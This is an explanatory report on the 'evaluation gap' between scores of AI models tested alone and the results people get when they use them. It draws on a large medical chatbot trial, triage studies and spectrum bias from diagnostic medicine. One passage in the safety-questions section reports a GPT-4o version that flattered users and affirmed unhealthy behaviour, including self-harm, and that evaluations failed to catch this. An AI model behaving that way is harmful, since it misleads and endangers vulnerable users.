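# Why safety tests of AI models alone mispredict what happens when people use them

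## What a test of a model alone measures

Most of the evidence on whether AI systems are safe comes from testing the model by itself. In these model-only evaluations, an evaluator gives a model, typically a large language model like the one behind ChatGPT, a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores its outputs. The most common type is the benchmark, a standard set of questions with an answer key. Others measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, or test whether it can carry out a task such as breaking into a test computer. In a human-in-the-loop trial, by contrast, people use the system and researchers measure the results those people achieve. If researchers randomly assign who gets the system, the study is a randomized controlled trial (RCT), and a difference in results between the groups is evidence of the system's effect.

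Tests of a model alone can give very different results from trials with people. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) used ten medical cases, including a student who develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. Chatbots given the full written case named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, while people who consulted the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35% of cases and mostly chose the wrong level of care. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by 29 national governments, uses the term "evaluation gap" for cases where systems do well in controlled tests but worse in real conditions. Testing a model alone can also make it look more dangerous than it is, since a model that answers hard questions about laboratory work with viruses may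 still be of little use to a novice doing that work.

### Three scores for one task

A set of questions with known answers can yield three scores. The model-alone score is what the model gets when it answers by itself. The unaided score is what people get without the model, and the assisted score is what people get when they can consult it. Uplift is the assisted score minus the unaided score, and it can be negative.

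Evaluators usually publish only the model-alone score, which doesn't show how much the model would improve or worsen people's answers. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, people get 60 right unaided, and the model's 10 errors all fall on questions that people get right. People using the model would score 100 if they always picked the better of the two answers and 50 if they always picked the worse. A model-alone score of 90% is therefore compatible with an uplift anywhere from +40 to −10 points, even if people describe every problem well to the model.

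Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, measured all three scores on the same questions. They took 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, and recruited 650 online workers for the main study. Each worker answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and earned ten cents per correct answer. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, so workers had to put the question to the chatbot themselves. For the model-alone score they gave each model the full text of every question 50 times and let it answer freely. These are the results for GPT-4o, with the assisted scores of workers who went straight to the chatbot:

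| Subject | Model alone | People unaided | People with the model | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 99% | 78% | 92% | +14 |
| Conceptual physics | 97% | 55% | 84% | +29 |
| High school mathematics | 85% | 41% | 70% | +29 |
| College mathematics | 73% | 28% | 52% | +24 |
| Moral scenarios | 72% | 73% | 79% | +6 |

In the bottom two rows, GPT-4o's own scores are one point apart. Using it raised people's scores by 24 points in college mathematics, to 52%, and by 6 points in moral scenarios, to 79%. Only the mathematics gain is distinguishable from zero, given sampling error. Across individual questions, the model-alone score correlated at 0.45 with the assisted score, where 1 would be a perfect match. If people's accuracy had followed the model's, the correlation would have been at least 0.88, even with sampling noise. The model-alone score correlated at only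 0.26 with people's improvement.

GPT-4o's average lead over Llama-3.1-8b also shrank, from 25 points when each model worked alone to 9 points when people used them. The model-alone score itself depended on the test procedure. When the researchers made GPT-4o reply with a single letter, as some public leaderboards do, its college mathematics score fell from 73% to about 45%.

Newer models have long since replaced both, and people who could paste in a whole question would probably score closer to the model alone. Even then, uplift would still be unknown, because it depends on how well people do without the model.

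"Without the model" needs a careful definition. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) report in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that the comparison group in studies of chemical and biological misuse often has basic internet access. Search engines now mix AI-written text into their results, so that group gets some AI help too. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) use a measure of how much the system changes what a person can do. The baseline can be what that person could do before ever using the system, or what they could do now if it were switched off. Someone who has lost a skill through months of AI use will show a large uplift against the second baseline and perhaps none against the first.

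The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts the research institute RAND, which applies it to any rise in human performance from access to AI, with the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which ties it to real-world harm by bad actors. OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model, in comparisons that involve no people. This report uses RAND's broad sense, but also counts falls in performance.

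### The vocabulary of diagnostic tests

Medicine ran into the same difficulty with scans and blood tests, and worked out a vocabulary for it. In the standard design, which Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) set out in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, researchers apply the test under study, called the index test, to a group of people. They then establish the truth by the best available method, the reference standard, and compare. For a scan the reference standard might be a tissue sample. For a chatbot that sorts medical cases into emergencies and everything else, it might be the verdict of a panel of doctors. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases:

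| | Emergency, per the doctors | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers "emergency" | 90 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 180 |
| Chatbot answers "not an emergency" | 10 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that the chatbot detects, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that it correctly clears, 810 out of 900, also 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are real, 90 out of 180, or 50%. The negative predictive value is the share of its all-clears that are correct, 810 out of 820, or about 99%.

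A patient who has just received an alarm cares about the positive predictive value, and that number depends on how common emergencies are. With prevalence *p*,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

When sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, 90% of alarms are real if half of all cases are emergencies, but only about 8% are real if one case in a hundred is an emergency. Pavlou and colleagues point out that researchers who choose the ratio of sick to healthy subjects cannot measure predictive values directly, because their data do not include the true prevalence. People who build AI test sets routinely choose such ratios. A filter for dangerous requests can therefore perform very well on a test set in which half the requests are harmful, and still raise mostly false alarms on real traffic, where harmful requests are rare.

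The arithmetic also depends on the reference standard being correct. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study in which chest scans for COVID-19 had a specificity of only 25%. That figure was probably too low, because the laboratory test used as the reference standard missed some early infections. AI benchmarks have faulty answer keys too. In the MMLU subjects that Chang and colleagues used, earlier reviewers had passed 92% to 99% of the questions they checked, and Chang and colleagues dropped the ones that failed.

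None of the four cells includes what the patient did next. A chatbot with perfect sensitivity helps nobody if the patient stays at home.

The same table can be applied to whole models, with the safety evaluation as the index test and what happens when people use the model as the reference standard. A positive result means the model is judged dangerous. A false negative is a model that passes but causes harm in use, and a false positive is a model that fails but would have caused none.

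### From accuracy to outcomes

When hospitals rushed to buy CT scanners in the 1970s, the physician Harvey Fineberg complained that a diagnostic test is remote from the health of the patient, and that the difference it makes to health is its ultimate value. Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, spelled out the steps in between as six levels. Their scheme is about medical images, but it carries over to AI without much strain:

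| Level | In medical imaging | Comparable AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Quality of the image | Whether the system gives consistent answers to the same prompt |
| 2. Accuracy | Sensitivity and specificity | Benchmark scores, refusal rates, tests of dangerous knowledge |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Change in the doctor's diagnosis | Change in a user's answer after consulting the model |
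| 4. Treatment | Change in the plan for the patient | Change in what the user decides to do, such as calling an ambulance |
| 5. Patient outcome | Survival, illness, quality of life | Users' health or learning; whether an attacker succeeds |
| 6. Value to society | Costs and benefits overall | Effects on employment, crime or public spending |

Most AI evaluations are at the first two levels. The usual measures Mondal and Bhardwaj list include word overlap with a reference text, the rate at which generated code passes its tests, and how often raters prefer one output to another, all of which are properties of the output.

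Even in medical AI, which has regulators and has had Fryback and Thornbury's scheme for three decades, most studies stay at the scheme's lower levels. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published evidence on 173 radiology products certified for sale in Europe. In this update, which ran to March 2023, 57% of 421 papers dealt with accuracy and about 24% with level three or higher, up from 22% in the 2020 review. A third of the products had no peer-reviewed evidence.

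Fryback and Thornbury held that success at each lower level is necessary but never sufficient for success at higher levels. The "never sufficient" claim has held up well. Evaluators can study outcomes before they finish studying accuracy, although the "necessary" claim is easily misread as ruling this out. *Proposals for a Phased Evaluation of Medical Tests* (Lijmer, Leeflang and Bossuyt, 2009) compared 19 such schemes and rejected that reading, concluding that accuracy studies are neither sufficient nor always necessary for showing that patients benefit.

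They were also unenthusiastic about the middle levels. A doctor can confidently revise a treatment plan and leave the patient no better off. The middle levels are also hard to measure. In the early 1970s, University of Michigan researchers studying how much X-rays of the urinary tract changed treatment needed doctors to give a treatment plan before the X-ray, and the doctors resisted.

The scheme needs an amendment for safety. Information generally has to be accurate to help a patient, but inaccurate information can do harm without success at the lower levels, as long as somebody follows it.

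### Three safety questions

Asking whether an AI system is safe can mean asking at least three things: whether it helps ordinary users without harming them, whether it helps malicious users, and whether a human reviewer can catch its errors. A misleading score from a test of the model alone causes a different problem in each case.

For ordinary users, what matters is how they fare with the system compared with how they would have fared without it. If a test score overstates the benefit, a company releases the system early and people rely on advice that leaves them worse off than a web search would have. If the score understates it, people go without something useful. Some harms never enter the score, because a test with an answer key is poorly suited to finding them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed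 in April 2025 to detect that a version of GPT-4o had become excessively sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them. The model went on to affirm unhealthy behavior in some users, including self-harm.

When a user is malicious, the system causes harm by being useful. The relevant measure is uplift, or how much more the attacker can do with the system than without it. The *Singapore Consensus* defines "uplift studies" as comparisons between users with and without access to the system. A test of the model alone can overstate the danger, because the model's knowledge may not help an unskilled person succeed, which is what the biology trials set out to measure. It can also understate the danger, because the model may be capable of worse behavior than the evaluator managed to draw out.

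Several developers have reported that they cannot rule out dangerous biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models. The *Singapore Consensus*, following the *International AI Safety Report*, calls their situation an evidence dilemma, because safeguards adopted early may prove unnecessary, while waiting for clear evidence can leave a real risk neglected. Neglecting a real risk is the much worse mistake. Needless safeguards cost money and hinder legitimate biologists, but a developer can relax them later, whereas nobody can undo a successful attack. Average uplift is also a weak guide to this risk, since one capable attacker may be enough to carry out an attack.

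When a person reviews a system's output, the result also depends on what share of the system's errors the reviewer catches. Evaluators often report only an error rate. Schwartz and Waters (2026) object in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that this figure leaves out whether users notice and correct the errors or trust them and pass them on. The share of people who catch an error can vary greatly from one error to the next. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants judged medical cases as benign or cancerous, at first alone and then with an AI's prediction. They were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. Two of the cases were cancers that the AI had labeled benign, and 86% of participants answered correctly on one but only 12% on the other.

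If an AI gets 5% of cases wrong, reviewers who catch 86% of its mistakes leave 0.7% of all cases wrong, while reviewers who catch 12% leave 4.4%. A hospital that planned for the higher catch rate but got the lower one would have about six times as many errors as it expected, even though the AI's own error rate was still 5%.

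## A trial in which accurate chatbots did not help their users

In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the chatbots did far better alone than when people consulted them. The researchers kept the conversations, so it is possible to find where the right answer was lost.

### How the trial worked

Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and decided what to do as though it were happening to them at home. The conditions ranged from a common cold and hay fever to a blood clot in the lung. Each scenario also included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

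Participants chose which health service they needed from five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. They then listed, in their own words, the medical conditions that had led them to that choice.

Two groups of doctors provided the correct answers. Three doctors revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the right service for each one. Four others, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers merged their lists. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the merged list, even if it also named wrong ones. Software matched the answers to the list, allowing for misspellings. In a sample of 200 answers that the researchers also scored by hand, the software wrongly accepted two and wrongly rejected two.

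The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website. The researchers collected 600 responses from each of the four groups. They preregistered the trial by publishing their design and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards.

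### Where the right answer got lost

The table follows the share of cases with at least one relevant condition, from the chatbot alone to the participant's final answer.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
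| Points lost before the chatbot named a relevant condition | 29 | 32 | 18 |
| Points lost afterwards | over 31 | over 32 | over 38 |

On average, accuracy fell about 26 points because no relevant condition came up in the conversation, and at least 34 more because participants didn't give one that had come up. The second loss may be larger, because some participants could have thought of a right answer that their chatbot never mentioned.

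Bean and colleagues plot the final share for each model, but their text says only that all were below 34.5%. They also give 95% confidence intervals for the average number of relevant conditions per answer: 0.42 to 0.54 for GPT-4o users, 0.39 to 0.50 for Llama 3 users and 0.34 to 0.43 for Command R+ users. Users of Command R+, the model that mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, apparently named the fewest. The intervals are wide enough that this ranking could be partly luck, but it gives no reason to think that the chatbot that mentions relevant conditions most often will have the best-informed users.

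The control group did better, naming 0.55 to 0.67 relevant conditions per answer. Their odds of naming at least one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named one, then about 47% of the control group did, and the uplift was roughly −13 points. People in the control group were also 1.57 times more likely to name one of the "red flag" conditions, the serious ones the doctors had marked.

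Choosing the right service usually matters more to a patient than naming the illness, but the chatbots were much less accurate at it, even on their own. GPT-4o alone chose correctly in 64.7% of cases, Command R+ in 55.5% and Llama 3 in 48.8%. Across all four groups, participants chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. No chatbot group differed detectably from the control group, and for Llama 3, even the difference between the model's accuracy alone and that of its users could be due to chance. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

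"No detectable difference" does not rule out a modest benefit or harm, because with 600 responses in each group, the margin of error on a comparison is between five and six points either way. Bean and colleagues go further on their project page, writing that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment", which is true of naming conditions but not of choosing a service. The University of Oxford's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, makes only the narrower claim that chatbot users did not make better decisions.

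A company that relied on user satisfaction would have missed the problem. In a survey after the trial, Bean and colleagues found that GPT-4o users were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes.

### What went wrong in the conversations

To see why relevant conditions did not come up, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's opening message left out information the chatbot needed. Seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked, and the other nine never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Patients also leave out such details when they talk to doctors, but doctors ask for them.

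In one example, two GPT-4o users had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is the classic warning sign of such a bleed. Bean and colleagues treat the different answers as inconsistency because the messages were so alike, but part of the problem was a missing detail that GPT-4o needed to ask about. Telling the first user to lie down was still bad advice, because a terrible headache with a stiff neck calls for urgent care however it began.

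The chatbots also made errors that missing information doesn't explain. In two conversations, the chatbot gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that was not central to the case. One chatbot recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. Some participants also made it harder for the chatbot to help by asking narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress. Thirty transcripts are too few to measure precisely how much people and models each contributed to the failures.

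Judging the conversations in more depth is also difficult. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters assessed the communication in twelve of the trial's conversations without knowing which model the participant had used or how well the participant had done. When a chatbot failed to respond, one rater interpreted this as a technical fault and the other as hostility.

It is easier to explain why participants left out relevant conditions that had come up in their conversations. Chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of those suggestions were correct. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random would have given 34%, so participants were barely better than chance at telling the correct suggestions from the incorrect ones.

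As a rough estimate, if each successful conversation contained exactly one relevant condition and participants kept 1.33 of every 2.21 suggestions at random, they would keep the relevant one about 60% of the time. The share of cases with a right answer would then fall from 69% to 41%. That drop would account for most of the loss even if nobody distrusted or ignored the chatbot. This suggests that ranking suggestions clearly could help users more than improving the chatbot's medical knowledge.

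Some participants questioned what the chatbot told them. One with the kidney stone scenario steered Llama 3 away from its initial misreading of the symptoms and reached the right conclusion. Another deliberately withheld information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later. By contrast, one person explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

### Exam questions and simulated patients

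Developers seldom run a trial with 1,298 people to find out whether a medical chatbot is safe. They usually rely on exam questions, and increasingly on conversations with simulated users. Bean and colleagues tried both of these methods on the same three models.

The researchers compared users' scores with the models' scores on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark that draws on medical licensing exams. They chose questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios, which gave 30 pairs of scores, one for each model and scenario. The exam score was higher than the users' score for naming conditions in all 30 pairs, and for choosing a service in 26. In several cases a model got more than 80% of the exam questions right while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' scores, so a developer could not have predicted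 how users would do by subtracting a fixed number of points from the exam score.

The lack of correlation is probably partly due to noise. The exam had only 6 questions on tinnitus and 10 on bleeding around the brain, so one lucky answer could move a score by 10 to 17 percentage points. A larger exam might have shown a weak relationship, but a strong one seems unlikely because exam questions supply all the facts, while the trial's participants often left some out.

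For the simulated arm, the researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three chatbots. They repeated this ten times per scenario and model, for 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right service 57.3% of the time. Compared with giving the chatbots the scenarios directly, using simulated patients lowered the rate of naming a relevant condition by a little over half as much as using real people did.

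For most purposes, it matters more whether a simulation can identify the cases that will go badly. The researchers therefore fitted a line predicting real people's scores on each scenario from the simulated patients' scores. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did ten points better on a scenario, real people did too, while a slope of 0 would mean that the simulated scores did not help predict the real ones.

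| Slope | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a service | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |
| Naming a condition | −0.01 ± 0.34 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The simulation was useless for predicting how well people would name conditions. For choosing a service, the slopes understate its predictive value. Simulated patients behaved almost identically from one run to the next, and in 26 of the 30 combinations either all ten chose the right service or none did. Real people's scores were much less extreme. If the simulated scores run from 0% to 100% and the real ones only from, say, 20% to 70%, the slope will be about 0.5 even when the simulation ranks every scenario correctly. A slope of 0.33 therefore suggests some predictive value, though each line is based on only ten scenarios. Newer and better-designed simulations might predict better.

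### Weak points

The scoring rule probably exaggerates the gap in naming conditions. One match was enough and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so listing more conditions raised the chance of being right. Participants listed 1.33 on average, while a chatbot that receives the full scenario and the instruction to name all relevant conditions can easily list five or six. Some of the fall from 95% to below 35% may therefore reflect shorter lists rather than worse understanding. This problem affects the comparison between chatbot users and the control group less, because both were people filling in the same form. It does not affect the choice of service, where everybody gave one answer. The average gap between the models and their users there was about 13 points, compared with 60 for naming conditions.

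The control group could search the web, and many of its members ended up on the NHS website, which offers free, professionally written advice for the same health service whose entry points made up the answer options. The comparison is demanding but fair, because uplift is measured against what people would otherwise use. It does limit where the result applies. The same chatbots might have come out ahead in a country with no equivalent of the NHS website, or among people who would otherwise consult nothing. A repeat of the trial today would also have to account for AI summaries in the control group's search results, which were still in limited use in 2024.

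The participants were not ill. They read about symptoms such as a headache, earned £2.25 each, and faced no consequences for a wrong answer. Bean and colleagues chose written scenarios to limit the risk to participants, and acknowledge that this leaves out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. It is hard to guess whether real patients would do better or worse. A person in real pain has more reason to take care and can answer questions that no scenario covers, but may also be frightened or confused. Spectrum bias, the error that arises when test cases differ from those met in practice, therefore affects this trial as well as the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues criticize.

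Overall performance was also rather low. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites a review of four studies in which laypeople chose the right level of care 47% to 62% of the time, compared with 43% in this trial. Perhaps the scenarios were hard, or five options left more room for error. Either way, the differences between the groups are more informative than the percentages.

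The preregistration covers only the experiment with people. Bean and colleagues later added the tests of the models alone, the exam questions and the simulated patients to help explain what they had found. The comparison between chatbot users and the control group is therefore the result best protected against selective analysis, while the gap between models and users, which has attracted more attention, is exploratory. The gap in naming conditions is too large for selective analysis to have created, but the researchers had some freedom in setting up the tests of the models. For example, they asked for the service and the conditions in separate prompts because the models were less likely to follow the required format when asked for both at once.

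The researchers replaced 98 participants because technical failures kept some chatbots from responding in time. Another 101 people dropped out after the trial began. Each group lost a similar number, between 20 and 30, so dropout is unlikely to explain the result.

All three models date from 2024 and are now far behind the best ones, so the result may not hold for newer models. Bean and colleagues say newer models will probably do better on medical benchmarks, but that it is unclear whether their users will. The models they tested already named conditions almost perfectly on their own, so better medical knowledge could have done little to close the gap between the models' accuracy and their users'. Newer models could close it by asking better questions and giving clearer answers.

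### Trials since then

It is still unclear whether the gap has narrowed. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the trial's authors answers the complaint about old models by saying that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Several tests of triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) appeared in 2026, but tests without users can only partly support that claim.

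In one such test, *CARE-Bench* (2026), researchers put 11 models through simulated rounds of triage. When prompted for the task, the models were right 66.9% of the time if they had enough information and 33.5% of the time if they did not. Their accuracy depended heavily on whether they recognized that information was missing. This is consistent with the conversations Bean and colleagues read, but the test did not measure what users do with the advice. Researchers also disagree about the error rates of models tested alone. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, researchers published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), argued that the required answer format accounts for some of the failures found in such tests.

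*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), from Google, is the largest study with real users. It offered a chatbot to Fitbit users in the United States who had symptoms of their own, and 13,917 of them completed at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the chatbot, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four asked for more information, using either the questions that medical students learn to ask or questions the chatbot chose itself.

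The four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one, where accuracy meant that the user's actual diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five suggestions. Accuracy was similar whether the questions came from the medical curriculum (77.5%) or from the model itself (72.1%). This is good evidence that a chatbot can recover much of the information users leave out by asking for it. The participants had real symptoms, unlike those in Bean and colleagues' study.

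The study by Breda and colleagues is weaker evidence that users end up better off. They scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what users believed or did after reading it. They had no group without a chatbot, and they relied on users to report the true diagnosis, which only 1,228 did. They also attribute the drop in the earlier trial largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from users. That doesn't fit the trial's figures, since more than half of the drop came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. A list of five diagnoses is more likely to include the right one, but if people choose among suggestions almost at random, the extra wrong ones might even make that part of the drop larger.

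Doctors at a clinic in Boston tried a Google chatbot on 98 patients in the days before their appointments. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to end one under the safety rules set beforehand, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). They corrected the chatbot or added something in up to six conversations. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. The study shows that such a system can operate in a clinic, but it cannot show how the same patients would have fared at home with only the chatbot to consult, because it had no comparison group, a doctor was watching and the patients already had appointments.

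There is also some evidence that AI tools can help their users. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarizes a study in which patients were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately after consulting an AI symptom checker. The researchers looked at actual care as well as intentions, which is rare. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, found ten studies on symptom assessment and self-care, which consisted mostly of what people said about using chatbots. But a change after people use a tool is weaker evidence than a difference between people who used it and people who did not.

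Another approach is to train the users. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, gave 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini, and randomly assigned about half of them to take short video lessons first, on skills such as how to start a conversation. Those who took the lessons wrote more and scored higher on a measure of how well they understood their health needs, 2.95 against 2.34. Because everyone used the chatbot, the trial measured the benefit of the lessons, not of the chatbot. The improvement of 0.61 points was about half the 1.25 points that Li and colleagues had found when they tested the lessons on simulated patients beforehand.

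The closest thing to a repeat of the Oxford trial is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registered trial that finished in July 2025. It enrolled 6,360 people, almost five times as many as Bean and colleagues had. According to a second listing, Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, participants used either the Chinese model DeepSeek or an ordinary search engine, and the researchers planned to compare their decisions with their first guesses, with doctors' decisions and with the model's own answers. That design gives scores on the same cases for the model alone, for people without help and for people with help.

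## Spectrum bias: when test cases differ from real ones

In Bean and colleagues' trial, the chatbots received complete cases when tested alone but often incomplete ones from users, so their scores when tested alone overstated how well they would do in conversation. In medicine, this problem is called spectrum bias. It occurs when an estimate of a test's accuracy is wrong because the cases in the study differ in kind or difficulty from those the test is used on in practice.

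### Easy cases make a test look good

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why many diagnostic tests had started with excellent results and then proved useless. One of the two causes was that researchers had tried the tests on too narrow a range of patients. Their examples included the test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that bowel tumors release into the blood. According to *CEA Monitoring in Colorectal Cancer*, the test detects about 36% of cancers in stages I and II, 74% in stage III and 83% in stage IV. Researchers who try it on patients with advanced cancer will therefore find that it detects around 80% of cases, but a doctor who uses it to look for early cancers in people who feel well will miss almost two out of three.

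The choice of healthy subjects also matters, because few substances in the blood are specific to one disease. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a protein that helps doctors diagnose heart failure but can also rise in kidney failure. Hardly any healthy volunteers have kidney failure, so a study that uses them for comparison will find too few false alarms.

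Most diseases are a matter of degree, and every measurement has some error, so mistakes concentrate among people close to the cut-off between sick and healthy. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this with two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. In the first, many people were near the cut-off, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the second, the sick and the healthy were well separated, and the test's sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 99%.

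Spectrum bias also occurs outside medicine. In *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, Kane (2013) examined the evidence that trained US police officers can recognize drivers impaired by drugs. In a laboratory study, officers were worse at spotting people on lower doses of every drug tested at more than one dose. The study's headline accuracy figures came from doses three and six times the usual prescription. A second study enrolled only drivers who had already been arrested and whose impairment was apparent on a "cursory exam".

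### How large the error is

Spectrum bias is usually worst in case-control studies, where researchers recruit known patients and healthy people separately. Pavlou and colleagues call the two groups "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". They cite a 1999 review of 184 studies in which this design overestimated diagnostic performance threefold, compared with studies that recruited everyone from a single clinical population.

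"Threefold" does not mean that a test with a reported accuracy of 90% is really 30% accurate. It refers to the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)].

If a study reports a sensitivity and specificity of 90% each, the ratio is 9 × 9 = 81. If that is three times too high, the true ratio is 27, which means a sensitivity and specificity of about 84% each. The test then makes about 16 errors per 100 cases instead of 10. The review's 95% confidence interval for the overestimate, from 2.0 to 4.5, corresponds to true values between 81% and 86% for each.

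A later analysis of 31 meta-analyses, which Pavlou and colleagues also cite, put the overestimate at a factor of 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy people. But only five studies, covering two tests, had that design, and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37. The bias was severe for a test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse, so dividing a biased study's result by a fixed number such as three cannot reliably correct it.

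Less obvious selection can also make a big difference. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of emergency clinicians using ultrasound to look for blood clots in the leg. The researchers enrolled every eligible patient in turn and found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Studies that had not enrolled patients in turn reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 92% to 100%, perhaps because they left out complicated or ambiguous patients. People who build AI benchmarks also have a reason to leave out ambiguous cases, since a question on which experts disagree has no clear answer to score against.

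Spectrum bias persists even though it is a known problem. *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls it "central" to the gap between how new cancer tests perform in early studies and in practice.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each kind of case, weighted by how common that kind is. If a share *w*₁ of cases is of the first kind and the system gets a share *a*₁ of them right, and so on for the other kinds, then

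overall accuracy = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …

Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time when it gets a complete description and 55% of the time when it gets a partial one. On a test where 80% of descriptions are complete, it scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 55 = 87%. If only 30% of real users give complete descriptions, its accuracy in use is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 55 = 67%. The 20-point drop comes entirely from the different mix of complete and partial descriptions, because the chatbot's accuracy on each kind is unchanged.

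Those figures are invented. With the accuracies that CARE-Bench measured for triage with and without enough information, the same two mixes would give 60% and 44%.

An evaluator who knows how the mix of cases differs between the test and real use can correct for it by publishing the accuracy for each kind of case and weighting it by how often users bring that kind. The overall score is not enough, because a chatbot that scores 87% on the test would keep that score under a different mix only if it were equally accurate on complete and partial descriptions. The test also has to contain enough cases of each kind. If only 7% of 1,229 test cases are the kind users mostly bring, the accuracy on that kind depends on about 86 cases, and the margin of error is roughly ten points either way.

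### Rarity is a separate problem

Spectrum bias is easy to confuse with the effect of rarity on positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real. Suppose a detector of harmful messages has 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity. If half of all messages are harmful, about 98% of its alarms are real. If one message in a thousand is harmful, then out of 100,000 messages the detector catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 4.5% of its alarms are real. Its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases, so anyone who knows how rare harmful messages are can calculate the new predictive value without running another test.

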